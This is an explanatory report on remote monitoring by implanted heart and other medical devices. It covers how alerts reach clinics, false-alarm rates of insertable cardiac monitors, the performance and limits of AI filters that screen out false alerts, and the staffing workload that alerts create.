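# Health monitoring and automatic treatment by implanted medical devices: false alarms, privacy, safety and liability

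## What do implanted devices measure, and how does a reading reach a clinic or change a treatment?

Implanted medical devices are electronic devices that doctors place inside the body to sense, support or replace one of its functions. The pacemaker is the oldest in wide use. *Clinical experience with remote programming of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Prasad, Tietz and colleagues, 2026) dates the first permanent pacemaker to 1958 and describes how patient checks moved from office visits to signals sent over a telephone line and then, from about 2000, to automatic transmission. Today a heart implant typically sends its measurements from the patient's home to the manufacturer's servers, where a clinic reads them. This is called remote monitoring. Some implants also change treatment automatically, based on their own measurements.

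Software therefore does some of the monitoring and some of the treatment. How well this works depends on how often its alerts are right, what clinics do with them, and how automatic treatment fails. It also raises questions about who holds the data, who could tamper with the devices, and who is liable for an injury. Most of the research is on heart implants, and its findings may not apply to implants in the brain or arm.

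### The main devices

A pacemaker treats a heart that beats too slowly. In most models, a small case near the collarbone holds the battery and circuits, and one or more insulated wires, called leads, run from it into the heart. An electrode on the lead picks up the voltage of each heartbeat. When a beat doesn't arrive in time, the pacemaker sends a small pulse down the same lead. It also measures its battery voltage, the electrical resistance of its leads, and the share of heartbeats it has supplied. Newer leadless models sit entirely inside the heart.

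An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart for dangerous fast rhythms and stops them with rapid pacing or a shock. *Advances in Cardiovascular Wearable Devices*, a 2024 review, describes it as slightly larger than a pacemaker because it needs a bigger battery. Some pacemakers and defibrillators also treat heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs, by pacing both lower chambers so that they contract together.

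The insertable cardiac monitor, or implantable loop recorder, sits under the skin of the chest and stores stretches of heart rhythm that look abnormal. It gives no treatment. One current model is about 45 millimetres long. Doctors use the device mainly after unexplained fainting or a stroke with no known cause. In the stroke patients, they are looking for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers that raises the risk of stroke.

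Some people with heart failure have a pressure sensor implanted in the lung artery. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's page on one such product, *CardioMEMS HF System*, a doctor inserts the sensor through a thin tube. The patient takes a reading every day with a unit at home, and the clinician adjusts medicines based on the pressures.

A deep brain stimulator sends electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain to control the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Spinal cord stimulators send pulses to the spinal cord to relieve chronic pain, and some models measure how the nerves respond to each pulse. An implanted glucose sensor measures sugar in the fluid under the skin and sends the readings to a phone. The sensor doesn't deliver treatment, but a separate insulin pump may use such readings to set a dose.

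Heart devices are better counted than other implants. About 1.7 million are implanted worldwide each year, according to the *2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement on practical management* by four heart-rhythm societies (Ferrick, Raj and colleagues, 2023). Access is very uneven. Germany had 1,148 pacemaker implantations per million people in 2023, including replacements, and Azerbaijan had 34 in 2024, according to the European Society of Cardiology's *Pacemaker implantations (per million people)*.

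The number of people living with a device is less certain. *Quality of Life Before and at 6 and 12 Months*, a 2026 study of pacemaker recipients, repeats an estimate of 3 million people with pacemakers and 600,000 new implants a year. The first figure looks low. If the implant rate were steady, it would mean people live with a pacemaker for only about five years on average. Medtronic, one of several makers, also reports 2 million patients on its monitoring network, and says more than a million people have received its insertable monitors.

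### The path of one reading

For example, a man who has had an unexplained stroke may have an insertable cardiac monitor. At eleven on a Friday night, his heart goes into atrial fibrillation for ten minutes, but he feels nothing. *Expert Consensus Statement* (Watanabe, Nishii and colleagues, 2026), the Japanese Heart Rhythm Society's statement on remote monitoring, reports that about 90% of atrial fibrillation episodes found this way cause no symptoms.

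The reading begins as a voltage between two electrodes on the monitor's case. The signal depends on where the doctor placed the monitor and on the patient's anatomy and movements. If the voltage is too small, the monitor misses real heartbeats (undersensing) and may register a pause that never happened. If it counts muscle activity or electrical interference as heartbeats (oversensing), it may wrongly register a fast rhythm. In pacemakers and defibrillators, the lead can also cause errors, because electrical noise from a lead that is starting to break can be mistaken for an arrhythmia (an abnormal rhythm).

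The device then analyses the signal with an algorithm written by the maker, using settings the clinic chooses within the maker's limits. Atrial fibrillation makes the intervals between heartbeats irregular, so the algorithm measures that irregularity. Newer versions also check for the small wave that normally precedes each beat and is absent during fibrillation. An episode must also last long enough to be recorded. Watanabe and colleagues list a detection time of two minutes for Medtronic's current monitor, and adjustable times starting at 30 seconds for those of Abbott and Biotronik. At the shortest setting on any of these monitors, the man's ten-minute episode is long enough, but a twenty-second episode would not be.

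The device then stores the episode, but its memory is small. According to the same tables, the Medtronic monitor can store about an hour of recordings and 100 episodes, with a limit of three episodes a day, while Biotronik's can store 60 episodes. When the memory is full, new episodes overwrite old ones, so a night of false detections can erase a real episode before anyone has seen it.

The implant sends its recording by radio to a bedside transmitter or a phone app, and this step depends largely on the patient. Abbott's fixed transmitter must be within three metres of the patient, and Biotronik's within two. *Long-Term Survival and Predictive Relevance of Nocturnal Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias*, a 2026 study of defibrillator patients that used Biotronik's system, adds that the transmitter must stay charged, away from electromagnetic interference and within reach of the mobile network. Ferrick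 and colleagues report that up to half of patients fail to activate the receiver. Varma (2023) gives the same share in *Highlights from the 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement on practical management*, but takes it from a 2015 paper, so the share may be lower now.

Even a working link does not transmit data live. Ferrick and colleagues define the industry's term "continuous connectivity" to mean that the device collects data all the time and transmits it at intervals, often once a day. If the man's monitor sends its data in the early hours, the record of the episode is sent on Saturday morning. If he is away for the weekend without the transmitter, the record is not sent until he is back within its range.

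The transmitter only relays the data to the maker's server, by mobile network, internet or telephone line. The maker's software compares the data with the alert criteria the clinic has set and, if one is met, notifies the clinic by e-mail, text message or phone. The clinic does not fully control the alerts. Biotronik, for example, lets staff adjust alerts on its website but prevents them from downgrading or switching off some that directly concern serious conditions.

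Clinic staff see the episode when they log in to the maker's website. Each maker has its own site, so a clinic whose patients have devices from five companies must check five sites, unless it pays for software that gathers the data on one screen. Clerks typically manage connections and schedules. A nurse or technician examines the recorded heart trace, because insertable monitors often report arrhythmias that did not occur, and a doctor makes the final judgement. Most clinics do this work in office hours, so nobody may look at the man's episode until Monday morning, some sixty hours after it happened. The doctor then decides whether he should start a medicine to prevent blood clots, and someone phones him if the clinic has his current number.

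Sending instructions back to the device is more tightly restricted. A clinic can change the settings of Medtronic's newer insertable monitors over the company's network. For pacemakers and defibrillators, where a wrong setting can do direct harm, staff normally use a special computer called a programmer while the patient is in a medical facility, though the expert may be elsewhere. Prasad and colleagues, some of whom work for Biotronik, counted 38,943 sessions of that company's remote support between April 2022 and April 2025. In 93% of them, a company representative operated the programmer remotely with permission from the clinician at the patient's side.

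### Scheduled reports, alerts and the patient's own button

Data reach the clinic for one of three reasons. The first is a scheduled transmission, which serves as a remote routine check-up on a date set by the clinic. Calvanese, D'Amore and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating remote CIED monitoring into heart failure care*, give the usual intervals as three to twelve months for pacemakers and three to six months for defibrillators, shortening to between one and three months as the battery runs down. The second is an alert, which goes out whenever a reading meets a programmed condition. The third is a transmission started by the patient, which is often possible when someone feels unwell. This is the main reason for people with unexplained fainting to have a monitor, since the doctor needs to know what the heart was doing when they fainted. Some systems lack this function, and *Patient-initiated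 transmissions in remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, a 2025 study, had to leave out Biotronik's devices for that reason.

Clinics sort alerts by urgency, usually into red and yellow. Ferrick and colleagues call an alert red when the problem could leave the patient without working therapy, such as an exhausted battery or a failing defibrillator lead. Yellow alerts deserve early review but can wait, such as when a resynchronization device is pacing both chambers less often than it should. Where to draw the line is a matter of judgement. The Japanese statement rates every defibrillator shock as red, while the international one recommends a red alert for more than two. The urgency of a reading can also depend on the patient's history. Under the Japanese scheme, six minutes of atrial fibrillation on an insertable monitor is red in someone who has had an unexplained stroke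 and yellow in anyone else.

The man's episode was a red alert that still waited until Monday, and the system is meant to work that way. Ferrick and colleagues consider it reasonable for clinics to deal with high-priority alerts within one business day, and the Japanese statement allows two days, not counting days when the clinic is closed. Both recommend telling patients clearly that remote monitoring does not replace an emergency service. Boston Scientific's manual for its network, *LATITUDE™ NXT Patient Management System*, likewise tells patients who feel unwell to call their doctor or an emergency number, and states that the system does not monitor continuously. Ferrick and colleagues find no evidence that clinics need to respond at night or at weekends, but they note that nobody has investigated whether doing so would help.

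The monitoring network offers little protection in a sudden crisis. A defibrillator can stop a lethal rhythm because it delivers a shock immediately, and the clinic learns of the shock afterwards. An insertable monitor can record the same rhythm but cannot stop it.

### What the algorithm is allowed to do

An algorithm may record an event, select it to be sent to the clinic, recommend a change of treatment, or make the change itself. These roles differ mostly in how many people could catch a mistake before it affects the patient.

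An insertable monitor records heart rhythm but does not treat it. Its algorithm stores any stretch of rhythm it marks as atrial fibrillation, and a nurse and a doctor both review the trace before the patient's care changes. Staff spend time reviewing false detections, and a patient may go undiagnosed if the algorithm misses an episode.

A pacemaker with programmed alerts compares its readings with set limits and sends a message only when a reading falls outside them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, a 2025 review, describes software that makes a similar selection after transmission, sorting incoming data into "safe," "caution" and "critical" so that clinics can concentrate on the last two. The danger is that a device correctly records something important but no one looks at it.

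HeartLogic, a feature of some Boston Scientific defibrillators, comes close to giving advice. It combines heart sounds, breathing rate, the electrical resistance of the chest, activity and night-time heart rate into one number that rises as heart failure worsens. When the number crosses a threshold, the clinic receives an alert and can see which measurements contributed to it. For example, if chest resistance suggests that fluid is building up, the clinician may increase the patient's diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed water). The software doesn't specify a drug or dose, and the clinician can decide not to act.

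In closed-loop therapy, a device adjusts treatment by itself based on what it measures. Adaptive deep brain stimulation is one example. Conventional stimulators deliver a constant level of current. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Initiative Research Leads to FDA Approval of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* explains that the adaptive kind adjusts stimulation in real time to signals it records from the patient's brain. People set the limits in advance, but no one reviews the individual adjustments before they take effect. A defibrillator's shock is also closed-loop therapy, and an error can mean a painful shock for a person who did not need one. A single modern defibrillator may store an episode, send an alert, compute a heart-failure score and deliver a shock.

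### Measuring whether an alert is right

In a hypothetical example, experts review 100 day-long heart recordings, find atrial fibrillation in 10 of them, and then compare their findings with the monitor's.

| | Experts find atrial fibrillation | Experts find none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor reports atrial fibrillation | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Monitor reports nothing | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

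Sensitivity is the share of real events that the algorithm detects, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. A false positive is an alert for an event that, according to expert review, did not happen, and here there are 9. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 8 out of 17, or 47%.

The positive predictive value depends heavily on who carries the device. If the same monitor, with 80% sensitivity and a tendency to misread one normal recording in ten, is used on 1,000 recordings of which only 10 contain atrial fibrillation, it still finds 8 of them but raises 99 false alarms. The positive predictive value drops to about 7%. A maker can therefore accurately quote a high sensitivity even when most of the alerts a clinic receives are wrong.

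A clinic that receives only alerts sees the table's top row but not the two missed cases, so researchers need a second, independent recording of the same heart to measure sensitivity. Setting a monitor to be more sensitive reduces missed episodes but increases false alarms. For patients with an unexplained stroke, Ferrick and colleagues advise setting the monitor's sensitivity to atrial fibrillation as high as possible and accepting more false alarms, because a missed episode could lead to another stroke.

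None of these measures shows whether an alert was useful. If a pacemaker reports atrial fibrillation in a patient who has had it permanently for years, the alert counts as a true positive, but nobody will act on it. An alert is actionable if it leads to a change in care, contact with the patient or a closer check.

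## How often are the alerts wrong, and can AI filter out the false ones?

An insertable cardiac monitor identifies rhythms mainly from the time between heartbeats. Each beat makes a tall spike, called the R wave, on the heart trace, and the monitor records when the voltage crosses a threshold. Its software then compares the intervals with a set of rules.

The rules for detecting pauses, slow rhythms and fast rhythms are simple limits. *Programming Optimization in Implantable Cardiac Monitors to Reduce False-Positive Arrhythmia Alerts* (Guarracini, Testolina and colleagues, 2022) lists the standard settings of Biotronik's Biomonitor III. This monitor records a pause if no beat arrives for more than three seconds, a slow rhythm if the average rate stays below 40 beats a minute for ten seconds, and a fast rhythm if 16 beats come at more than 180 a minute.

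For atrial fibrillation, the limits apply to irregularity instead of rate. The Biotronik monitor reports fibrillation when the intervals between heartbeats vary by more than about 12% for six minutes. Medtronic's monitors plot each change in interval against the change before it. *A Narrowband IoT Personal Sensor for Long-Term Heart Rate Monitoring* explains an algorithm of this type. In a steady heart, intervals of 800, 810 and 795 milliseconds give changes of +10 and −15, so the point is near the centre of the plot. In fibrillation, intervals of 620, 940 and 710 milliseconds give changes of +320 and −230, so the point is far from the centre. After two minutes, the points form a tight cluster if the heart is steady and a wide scatter if it is fibrillating. The software turns the scatter into a score and reports fibrillation when the score passes a threshold.

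### How a monitor mistakes one rhythm for another

Extra beats are a common cause of false alerts for atrial fibrillation. An early beat shortens one interval between beats and usually lengthens the next, so steady intervals of 800 milliseconds become 800, 500, 1,100, 800. The detection algorithm scores this pattern separately from true irregularity, which works if extra beats are occasional. When they come often and at varying times, the intervals can look much like those of fibrillation.

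If a heart beats once a second and the monitor misses three beats in a row (undersensing), it records a four-second gap and reports a pause. A monitor can also count extra signals as beats (oversensing), which can double the apparent heart rate. A smaller T wave follows each R wave, the spike used to detect a heartbeat, and a monitor that counts both will read 95 beats a minute as 190. *Coexistence of R-Wave Oversensing and Undersensing in an Implantable Loop Recorder* (Cwalina, Rutig and colleagues, 2025) describes a device that made both kinds of error.

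To avoid counting T waves as beats, the monitor raises its threshold after each beat and then lets it fall. It can miss a weak extra beat that arrives while the threshold is still high. A very strong extra beat can push the threshold so high that the monitor misses the normal beat that follows. Guarracini and colleagues found these faults in six of eight patients whose monitors had sent 526 false recordings in a month. In the four patients with weak extra beats, new settings cut false slow-rhythm alerts from 327 to zero, but in one of the four, false fibrillation alerts rose from 12 to 29. The study had no independent heart recording, so it could not show whether the new settings also made the monitors miss real events. Two of the researchers worked for Biotronik.

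### Four makers' monitors compared

The largest direct comparison is *Accuracy of implantable loop recorders* (Kamsani, Middeldorp and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly sampled 1,140 patients from a database of 6,756 at 25 centres, about 283 for each of four makers' devices. Trained physicians then judged all 25,826 alerts that these patients' monitors had sent.

| | Boston Scientific LUX-Dx | Medtronic LINQ II | Abbott Confirm Rx | Biotronik Biomonitor III |
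|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all alerts | 73% | 56% | 51% | 23% |
| Correct, fast-rhythm alerts | 61% | 29% | 27% | 62% |
| Share of alerts that were for atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm | 36% | 68% | 56% | 71% |

Results for the other rhythms varied even more. For slow rhythms, 96% of Boston Scientific's alerts were correct. Medtronic's device did worst of the four, at 36%, mainly because of undersensing. For pauses, Boston Scientific's device again did best, at 70%. Only 1% of Abbott's pause alerts were correct, and undersensing caused about 80% of the errors.

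Biotronik's low overall figure came largely from atrial fibrillation alerts. Extra beats alone caused 75.8% of the false ones, and extra beats combined with oversensing or noise caused another 5.3%. Oversensing alone caused 5.2%, natural variation in a normal rhythm 3.9%, noise 3.6% and slow rhythms 2.5%. The physicians could not determine the cause of the remaining 3.7%.

These alerts date from January 2022 to March 2023. Since then, Biotronik and Abbott have released newer monitors, and Medtronic has updated its software. Boston Scientific, which uses the results in its marketing, notes that the device tested was its first-generation monitor.

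The ranking is also uncertain. *Monitoring of Remotely Reprogrammable Implantable Loop Recorders* (2024) covered US veterans between March and June 2022 and found the reverse order for two of the same devices. Of 239 alerts from 117 Medtronic LINQ II monitors, 18% were false, compared with 38% of 300 alerts from 105 Boston Scientific LUX-Dx monitors. Staff had matched the settings to each patient's reason for having a monitor, and they reprogrammed devices that sent false alerts, which could have affected the result. With so few patients, a few monitors that sent many false alerts could also have changed it. Boston Scientific's device could have scored well in the larger study partly because it discarded doubtful episodes, some of them real.

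Longer episodes of atrial fibrillation reported by an implanted monitor are more likely to be real. Gala, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *"Real-world" performance of the Confirm Rx™ SharpSense AF detection algorithm*, reviewed 16,230 recordings from 232 British patients with known atrial fibrillation. Abbott's monitor was correct for 75% of all the episodes it reported, 88% of those lasting at least an hour, and 100% of those lasting a day.

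### Why an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

When a rhythm is rare, most alerts can be false even if the monitor is far more accurate than the one in the earlier example. Suppose the rhythm occurs on one day in 200, and the monitor detects it on 99% of those days and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Over 200,000 days of monitoring across many patients, it detects the rhythm on 990 of the 1,000 days when it occurs and raises 1,990 false alarms, so only 33% of its alerts are correct.

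A clinic could then add a filter, software that re-examines each flagged recording and sets aside those it classifies as normal. *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm* (Crespin, Rosier and colleagues, 2024) reports on one such filter, which removed 76.0% of false detections and kept 98.6% of true ones. At those rates, the example changes as follows.

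| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct | Real events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 990 | 1,990 | 33% | 10 |
| Monitor and filter | 976 | 478 | 67% | 24 |

The filter halves the number of alerts and doubles the share that are correct, but it also raises the number of missed events from 10 to 24. Whether it is worth using depends on how much a missed event harms the patient and what staff do with the time they save.

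Real alerts are spread less evenly across patients than in the example. In the sample Kamsani and colleagues studied, half of the patients' monitors sent five alerts or fewer, but the average was about 23, so a minority of the monitors must have sent most of the alerts.

The positive predictive value can also change sharply in the same group of patients once they have a diagnosis. *Clinical practice of continuous rhythm monitoring after embolic stroke of undetermined source* reports on 172 people whose stroke had no known cause. Over a median of about three and a half years, their monitors sent 17,742 alarms for suspected atrial fibrillation. Among patients not yet diagnosed, 1,121 alarms were false and 48 were correct and led to a diagnosis, so about 24 of every 25 were wrong. The other 16,573 alarms came from patients who already had a diagnosis, so those 1,121 false alarms make up only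 6% of the total. The stage before diagnosis matters most for these patients, because a correct alarm can then lead to treatment that prevents another stroke.

### Filters on the makers' servers

Medtronic's filter, AccuRhythm, is a neural network that runs on the company's servers. Medtronic trained it on more than a million heart recordings labelled by experts. It checks only suspected atrial fibrillation and suspected pauses in the heartbeat, and clinic staff do not see the episodes it classifies as false. Some episodes bypass the filter, including fibrillation lasting more than an hour and events that coincide with symptoms (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026, *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*).

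*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) reports how Medtronic's filter performed in tests. On 1,856 suspected fibrillation episodes from 955 patients, it removed 88.2% of false alerts and kept 99.2% of true ones. On 2,766 suspected pauses from 382 patients, it removed 97.4% of false alerts and kept every true one.

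Only 56% of LINQ II alerts were correct in the comparison of four makers, even though those monitors already had AccuRhythm. According to a Medtronic press release (2023), the first version removed 74.1% of false fibrillation alerts, and the better version reached all LINQ II monitors in July 2023. The comparison's data end before then, which partly explains the low figure. AccuRhythm also does not check slow or fast rhythms, and most LINQ II alerts for those rhythms were wrong.

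Results from ordinary clinics are more modest than Medtronic's. *Optimising implantable loop recorder alerts with artificial intelligence* (Arabia, Calvi and colleagues, 2025) looked back at 800 patients and found that AccuRhythm cut false pause alerts by 62% and false fibrillation alerts by 33%.

Alexander and colleagues compared alerts before and after four Scottish hospital sites switched on an AI filter in May 2025. Nearly all of their 445 patients had a monitor because of fainting. Staff saw 41% fewer alerts after the switch, down from 4,261 to 2,509. The filter hid 1,007 alerts, or 28.6% of those that would otherwise have reached staff, and the rest of the drop came from the monitors sending 745 fewer alerts for some other reason. Alexander and colleagues report no expert review of the hidden alerts and did not examine what happened to the patients. They give the second period as 12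 months, which cannot be right because the paper appeared in April 2026, 11 months after the switch. About 7% of the patients generated more than 90% of the alerts, so fixing or reprogramming a few monitors might save as much work as the filter does.

Katapadi and colleagues studied a much larger group of 19,320 patients at 140 US clinics. LINQ II monitors with AccuRhythm produced 58.5% fewer non-actionable alerts than other monitors. However, the researchers did not adjust for differences between the patients, and they counted repeated alerts for known arrhythmias as non-actionable, along with false alerts. Two of them worked for Medtronic, which paid the journal's open-access fee.

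Biotronik's SmartECG also checks slow and fast rhythms. It labels some recordings as probably false, but staff can still view them. Bisignani, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Implantable cardiac monitors*, ran the software on 61,517 recordings from 368 patients, and it marked 42.8% as false. The share was 86% for pauses but only 29% for slow rhythms. To check whether the software had marked real events as false, three physicians reviewed 2,000 recordings, 500 for each type of rhythm, and judged 708 to be real. SmartECG had marked 15 of those (2.1%) as false. This share was highest for atrial fibrillation, at 5 of 114. Some of the researchers worked for Biotronik.

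The company's own data can also be used to check the independent comparison. In the same sample, only 114 of the 500 recordings its monitor flagged as fibrillation (about 23%) actually showed it, so about 77% of these alerts were false before filtering.

Abbott has filters for atrial fibrillation and pauses on its Assert-IQ monitor. Like Medtronic's, they remove rejected episodes from the clinic's screen. In *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor*, Birgersdotter-Green, Ojeda and colleagues (2025) tested the fibrillation filter on 1,256 episodes, of which 1,004 were real. The filter kept all the real ones and removed 183 of the 252 false ones, which raised the positive predictive value from 80% to 94%. It removed 81% of the false episodes caused by natural variation in a normal rhythm but only 63% of those caused by extra beats. Five authors worked for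 Abbott, and many of the others had consulted for the company.

### Filters from independent companies

A clinic can also buy a filter from a company that doesn't make implants. An early one, from Cardiologs, removed up to two-thirds of false atrial fibrillation detections, according to Healio's *AI-based system can flag false positives for AF from implantable loop recorders* (2021). Such a filter can work with devices from several makers. If the device maker has its own filter, the clinic's filter re-checks the alerts that the maker's filter let through.

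The worked example uses the rates for the ILR ECG Analyzer from Implicity, a French company that sells monitoring software. Crespin and colleagues, several of whom worked there, tested it on 879 flagged episodes from 546 patients with older Medtronic monitors. A committee of heart specialists judged 516 episodes real, 283 false and 80 unreadable. The analyzer removed 215 of the false episodes but also removed seven real ones. None of those seven was a pause, a slow rhythm or a dangerous fast rhythm. The paper concludes that the software filters "nearly 100%" of false positives, which contradicts its result of 76%.

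The study's sample included only one episode of each type per patient, so rare events made up a larger share of it than a clinic would normally see. In an earlier test on an ordinary mix of episodes, the analyzer classified about a third of recordings as normal. That figure is a better guide to how much work the software could save.

Implicity has since tested a newer version on monitors from all four makers. *Performance of a cloud-based AI solution for reducing false positive alerts* (Varma, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) used 2,659 episodes from 1,710 patients, and at least one author worked for Implicity. On monitors without a maker's AI filter, the software removed 75.6% of false detections and kept 94.3% of true ones, so it lost about one real event in 18. On monitors that already had such a filter, it removed 61.6% and kept 98.3%. The first filter may have already caught the easier errors,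 which would explain the lower removal rate.

These percentages leave out the 22% of episodes that the reviewing committee found uninterpretable or could not classify with certainty. A clinic would still have to deal with such recordings. Cardiac Rhythm News' *Analyses reveal why false positives persist in AI-equipped implantable cardiac monitors* (2026) gives a fuller breakdown of the same episodes. Even among episodes from monitors with a manufacturer's AI, 32.9% needed no action and another 30.6% were indeterminate.

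The FDA cleared the new version in a letter dated July 2, 2026, as substantially equivalent to an existing product. According to Innolitics' *AI/ML, Software as a Medical Device, Real-World Evidence*, the evidence was retrospective, and the company had set its targets for sensitivity and specificity in advance. *Implicity ILR ECG Analyzer Receives FDA Clearance* (Hodson, 2026) repeats the company's statement that the software reduces false positives by "up to 76%". The more relevant figure is 62%, because the company promotes the software as a second layer on top of the device makers' filters. The new version was not yet on sale in the United States at the end of July.

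*A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* reports that filters of this kind exist only for insertable monitors, and describes an attempt to build one for pacemakers and defibrillators. In a test on recordings from one outside hospital, the network would have cut review work by 92% without filtering out any true fibrillation or related rhythm. It has not yet been through a trial in everyday use.

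### What "preserved sensitivity" leaves out

Companies often say that a filter preserves sensitivity, usually meaning that it keeps the real events the monitor has already flagged. Innolitics uses the more exact term "relative sensitivity" in its summary of the tests for Abbott's filters. If a monitor detects 80 of 100 real events and the filter keeps all 80, the relative sensitivity is 100%, but the patient's doctor still learns of only 80. Crespin and colleagues acknowledge that they had data only on flagged episodes.

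Birgersdotter-Green and colleagues could also count the events the implanted monitor missed, because their patients wore an external recorder for up to a week. In 135 patients with known atrial fibrillation, the external recordings showed 522 episodes of at least two minutes, and the implant detected 99.4% of them. In *Clinical evaluation of a small implantable cardiac monitor*, 82 patients with a Biotronik device were followed for about two days. The device detected 269 of 272 episodes of various rhythms and made 46 false detections.

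Modern monitors therefore seem to miss few episodes that are long enough to meet their detection rules. But a few days of recording cannot show how well a device works after two years, when the signal may have weakened. The results also don't cover episodes too short for the monitor to record, or real ones that false detections have overwritten in its memory.

Losses also add up when a clinic uses two filters. If the maker's filter keeps 99.2% of the true events and an independent one keeps 98.3% of what remains, about one true event in 40 is lost. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different studies. Katapadi and colleagues warn that layering too many filters may reduce sensitivity, and note that nobody has data on how each filter performs before and after another.

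Some of the lost events may not be real, since expert reviewers sometimes disagreed about what the recordings showed. In the SmartECG study, the first two physicians disagreed on 8.6% of the fibrillation recordings, far more than for other rhythms. In the Implicity study, one reviewer had at first called each of the seven lost events normal.

A lost event also matters less if the arrhythmia soon returns. Of the 15 patients with a real event that SmartECG rejected, 12 had another recording of the same arrhythmia that the software accepted, either earlier or within three days. Two had no further evaluation of that arrhythmia for the rest of the study. The danger is greatest for someone like the stroke patient with a single ten-minute episode. AccuRhythm's exception for fibrillation lasting more than an hour would not apply to him, and if the filter hid the recording, his doctor might never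 diagnose the fibrillation.

There is little direct evidence on whether filters harm patients. In the study of US veterans, researchers checked medical records and found no hospital admission, death or other adverse event that better detection could have helped to identify. But the study had only 222 patients and lasted about four months, so its result is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one in 75 patients.

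### Differences between patients

The strength of the R wave appears to matter a great deal. Arabia and colleagues found that all the false alerts left after filtering came from patients whose R waves were below 0.4 millivolts. Signals that weak are common. A quarter of the patients with Abbott's monitor had R waves of 0.29 millivolts or less a month after the implant.

It is less clear which patients have weak signals. Guarracini and colleagues cite one study of 135 patients in which poor sensing was unrelated to sex, age or body mass index, and another in which women and obese patients had smaller R waves on average. If the second finding is right, these groups may get more false alerts, but neither result measures alerts directly.

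The share of false transmissions also depends on why a patient has the monitor, ranging from 46% to 86% in older research that Guarracini and colleagues review. The number of recordings varies with the reason too. In the SmartECG study, patients with fainting or near-fainting produced 212 recordings a year before filtering, compared with 82 for those with an unexplained stroke.

There is little evidence on whether the filters work equally well for everyone. Crespin and colleagues did not collect their patients' sex or ethnicity, which they name as a possible source of bias. In both the SmartECG and Abbott studies, 38% of the patients were women, but neither study reports the filter's accuracy for women and men separately.

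## Do too many alerts cause clinics to miss the important ones?

Even if a filter removed every false alert, clinics would still receive many correct ones, often about problems they already know about. Discussions of this burden tend to conflate the number of alerts, the work they create, and alarm fatigue, which is a slower or weaker response to alarms after exposure to many that did not matter. A clinic with enough staff can answer thousands of alerts promptly. A small clinic can fall behind on a few dozen because a nurse is on leave, but that delay comes from a lack of time. A nurse with alarm fatigue has time to read the alert properly but expects it to be trivial because the last hundred were.

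### How many alerts arrive

O'Shea, Middeldorp and colleagues (2020), in *Remote monitoring alert burden*, counted the transmissions sent by 26,713 US patients' devices in the year ending in November 2019. Of the 205,804 transmissions, 82,797 were alerts. About 45% of patients had no alerts.

| | Pacemakers | Defibrillators | Insertable monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 46.7% | 34.5% | 18.8% |
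| Share of alerts | 31.0% | 18.9% | 50.1% |
| Alerts per patient | 2.1 | 1.7 | 8.2 |

At these rates, a clinic with 1,000 patients would receive about 31 transmissions each working day. About 12 of them would be alerts, and about three alerts a week would be red (urgent). Only 4.8% of alerts were red, and more than half of those came from defibrillators, which sent the fewest alerts per patient. Insertable monitors sent most of the non-urgent messages that staff had to read to find the urgent ones.

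Few alerts change a patient's treatment, even among people who are seriously ill. Lan, Donovan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of unscheduled remote monitoring transmissions*, followed 315 patients of a heart failure clinic in Perth, Australia, through 2023. Their devices sent 2,723 unscheduled transmissions, including both alerts and transmissions that patients started. Only 54 (2%) led to contact with the patient, and the clinic changed medicines 26 times and device settings 16 times. About 18 of the 26 medicine changes followed a sustained dangerous rhythm of the heart's lower chambers, which accounted for only 1% of the transmissions. The patients were already receiving specialist treatment, so there may have been little left to change. Lan and colleagues also did not count extra blood tests or scans.

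### How much work they make

Ferrick and colleagues cite an international study in which reading a transmission took an average of 13.6 minutes, or 11.5 minutes with software that gathers data from all the device makers. At that pace, the 7,700 transmissions a year from 1,000 patients would take about 1,500 to 1,750 hours, which is most of one full-time job. The study listed at least 15 tasks for each transmission, including diagnosis, contacting the patient, record-keeping and billing, and another 17 for running the service, such as scheduling and fixing failed connections.

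The four societies' 2023 consensus recommends at least three full-time staff per 1,000 patients, counting clinical and administrative staff. Ferrick and colleagues started with the time each type of device takes, including clinic visits. In the United States, this ranges from 2.1 hours per patient a year for a pacemaker to 9.3 hours for an insertable monitor. For a typical mix of devices, they calculated a need for 1.6 full-time staff in the United States and 1.3 in Europe. If insertable monitors made up 30% of the devices, the figure would rise to 2.3. They raised it to three to allow for other tasks, staff leave and possible weekend work. That last step is a judgement, and the Heart Rhythm Society's *Practical Management of the Remote Device Clinic*, a pocket guide to the consensus, grades the recommendation as "reasonable" and based on limited data.

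Remote monitoring does not necessarily add to a clinic's total work, because it also replaces visits. Ferrick and colleagues cite EuroEco, a European trial of defibrillator patients, in which staff time was 176 minutes with home monitoring and 178 without it.

### What the 2023 consensus advises on alerts

Ferrick and colleagues recommend that once a clinic knows enough about a problem, it should change the settings to receive only alerts that will lead to action. For example, if a patient's heart cannot carry signals from the upper to the lower chambers, the pacemaker is supposed to pace nearly every beat, so an alert about frequent pacing is useless. Ideally, the clinic would choose these settings when the patient receives the device.

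Some alerts should stay on. The Heart Rhythm Society gives high priority to alerts for a defibrillator shock, rapid pacing to stop a fast rhythm, a low battery, a rise in the energy needed to pace the heart, and abnormal electrical resistance in a lead.

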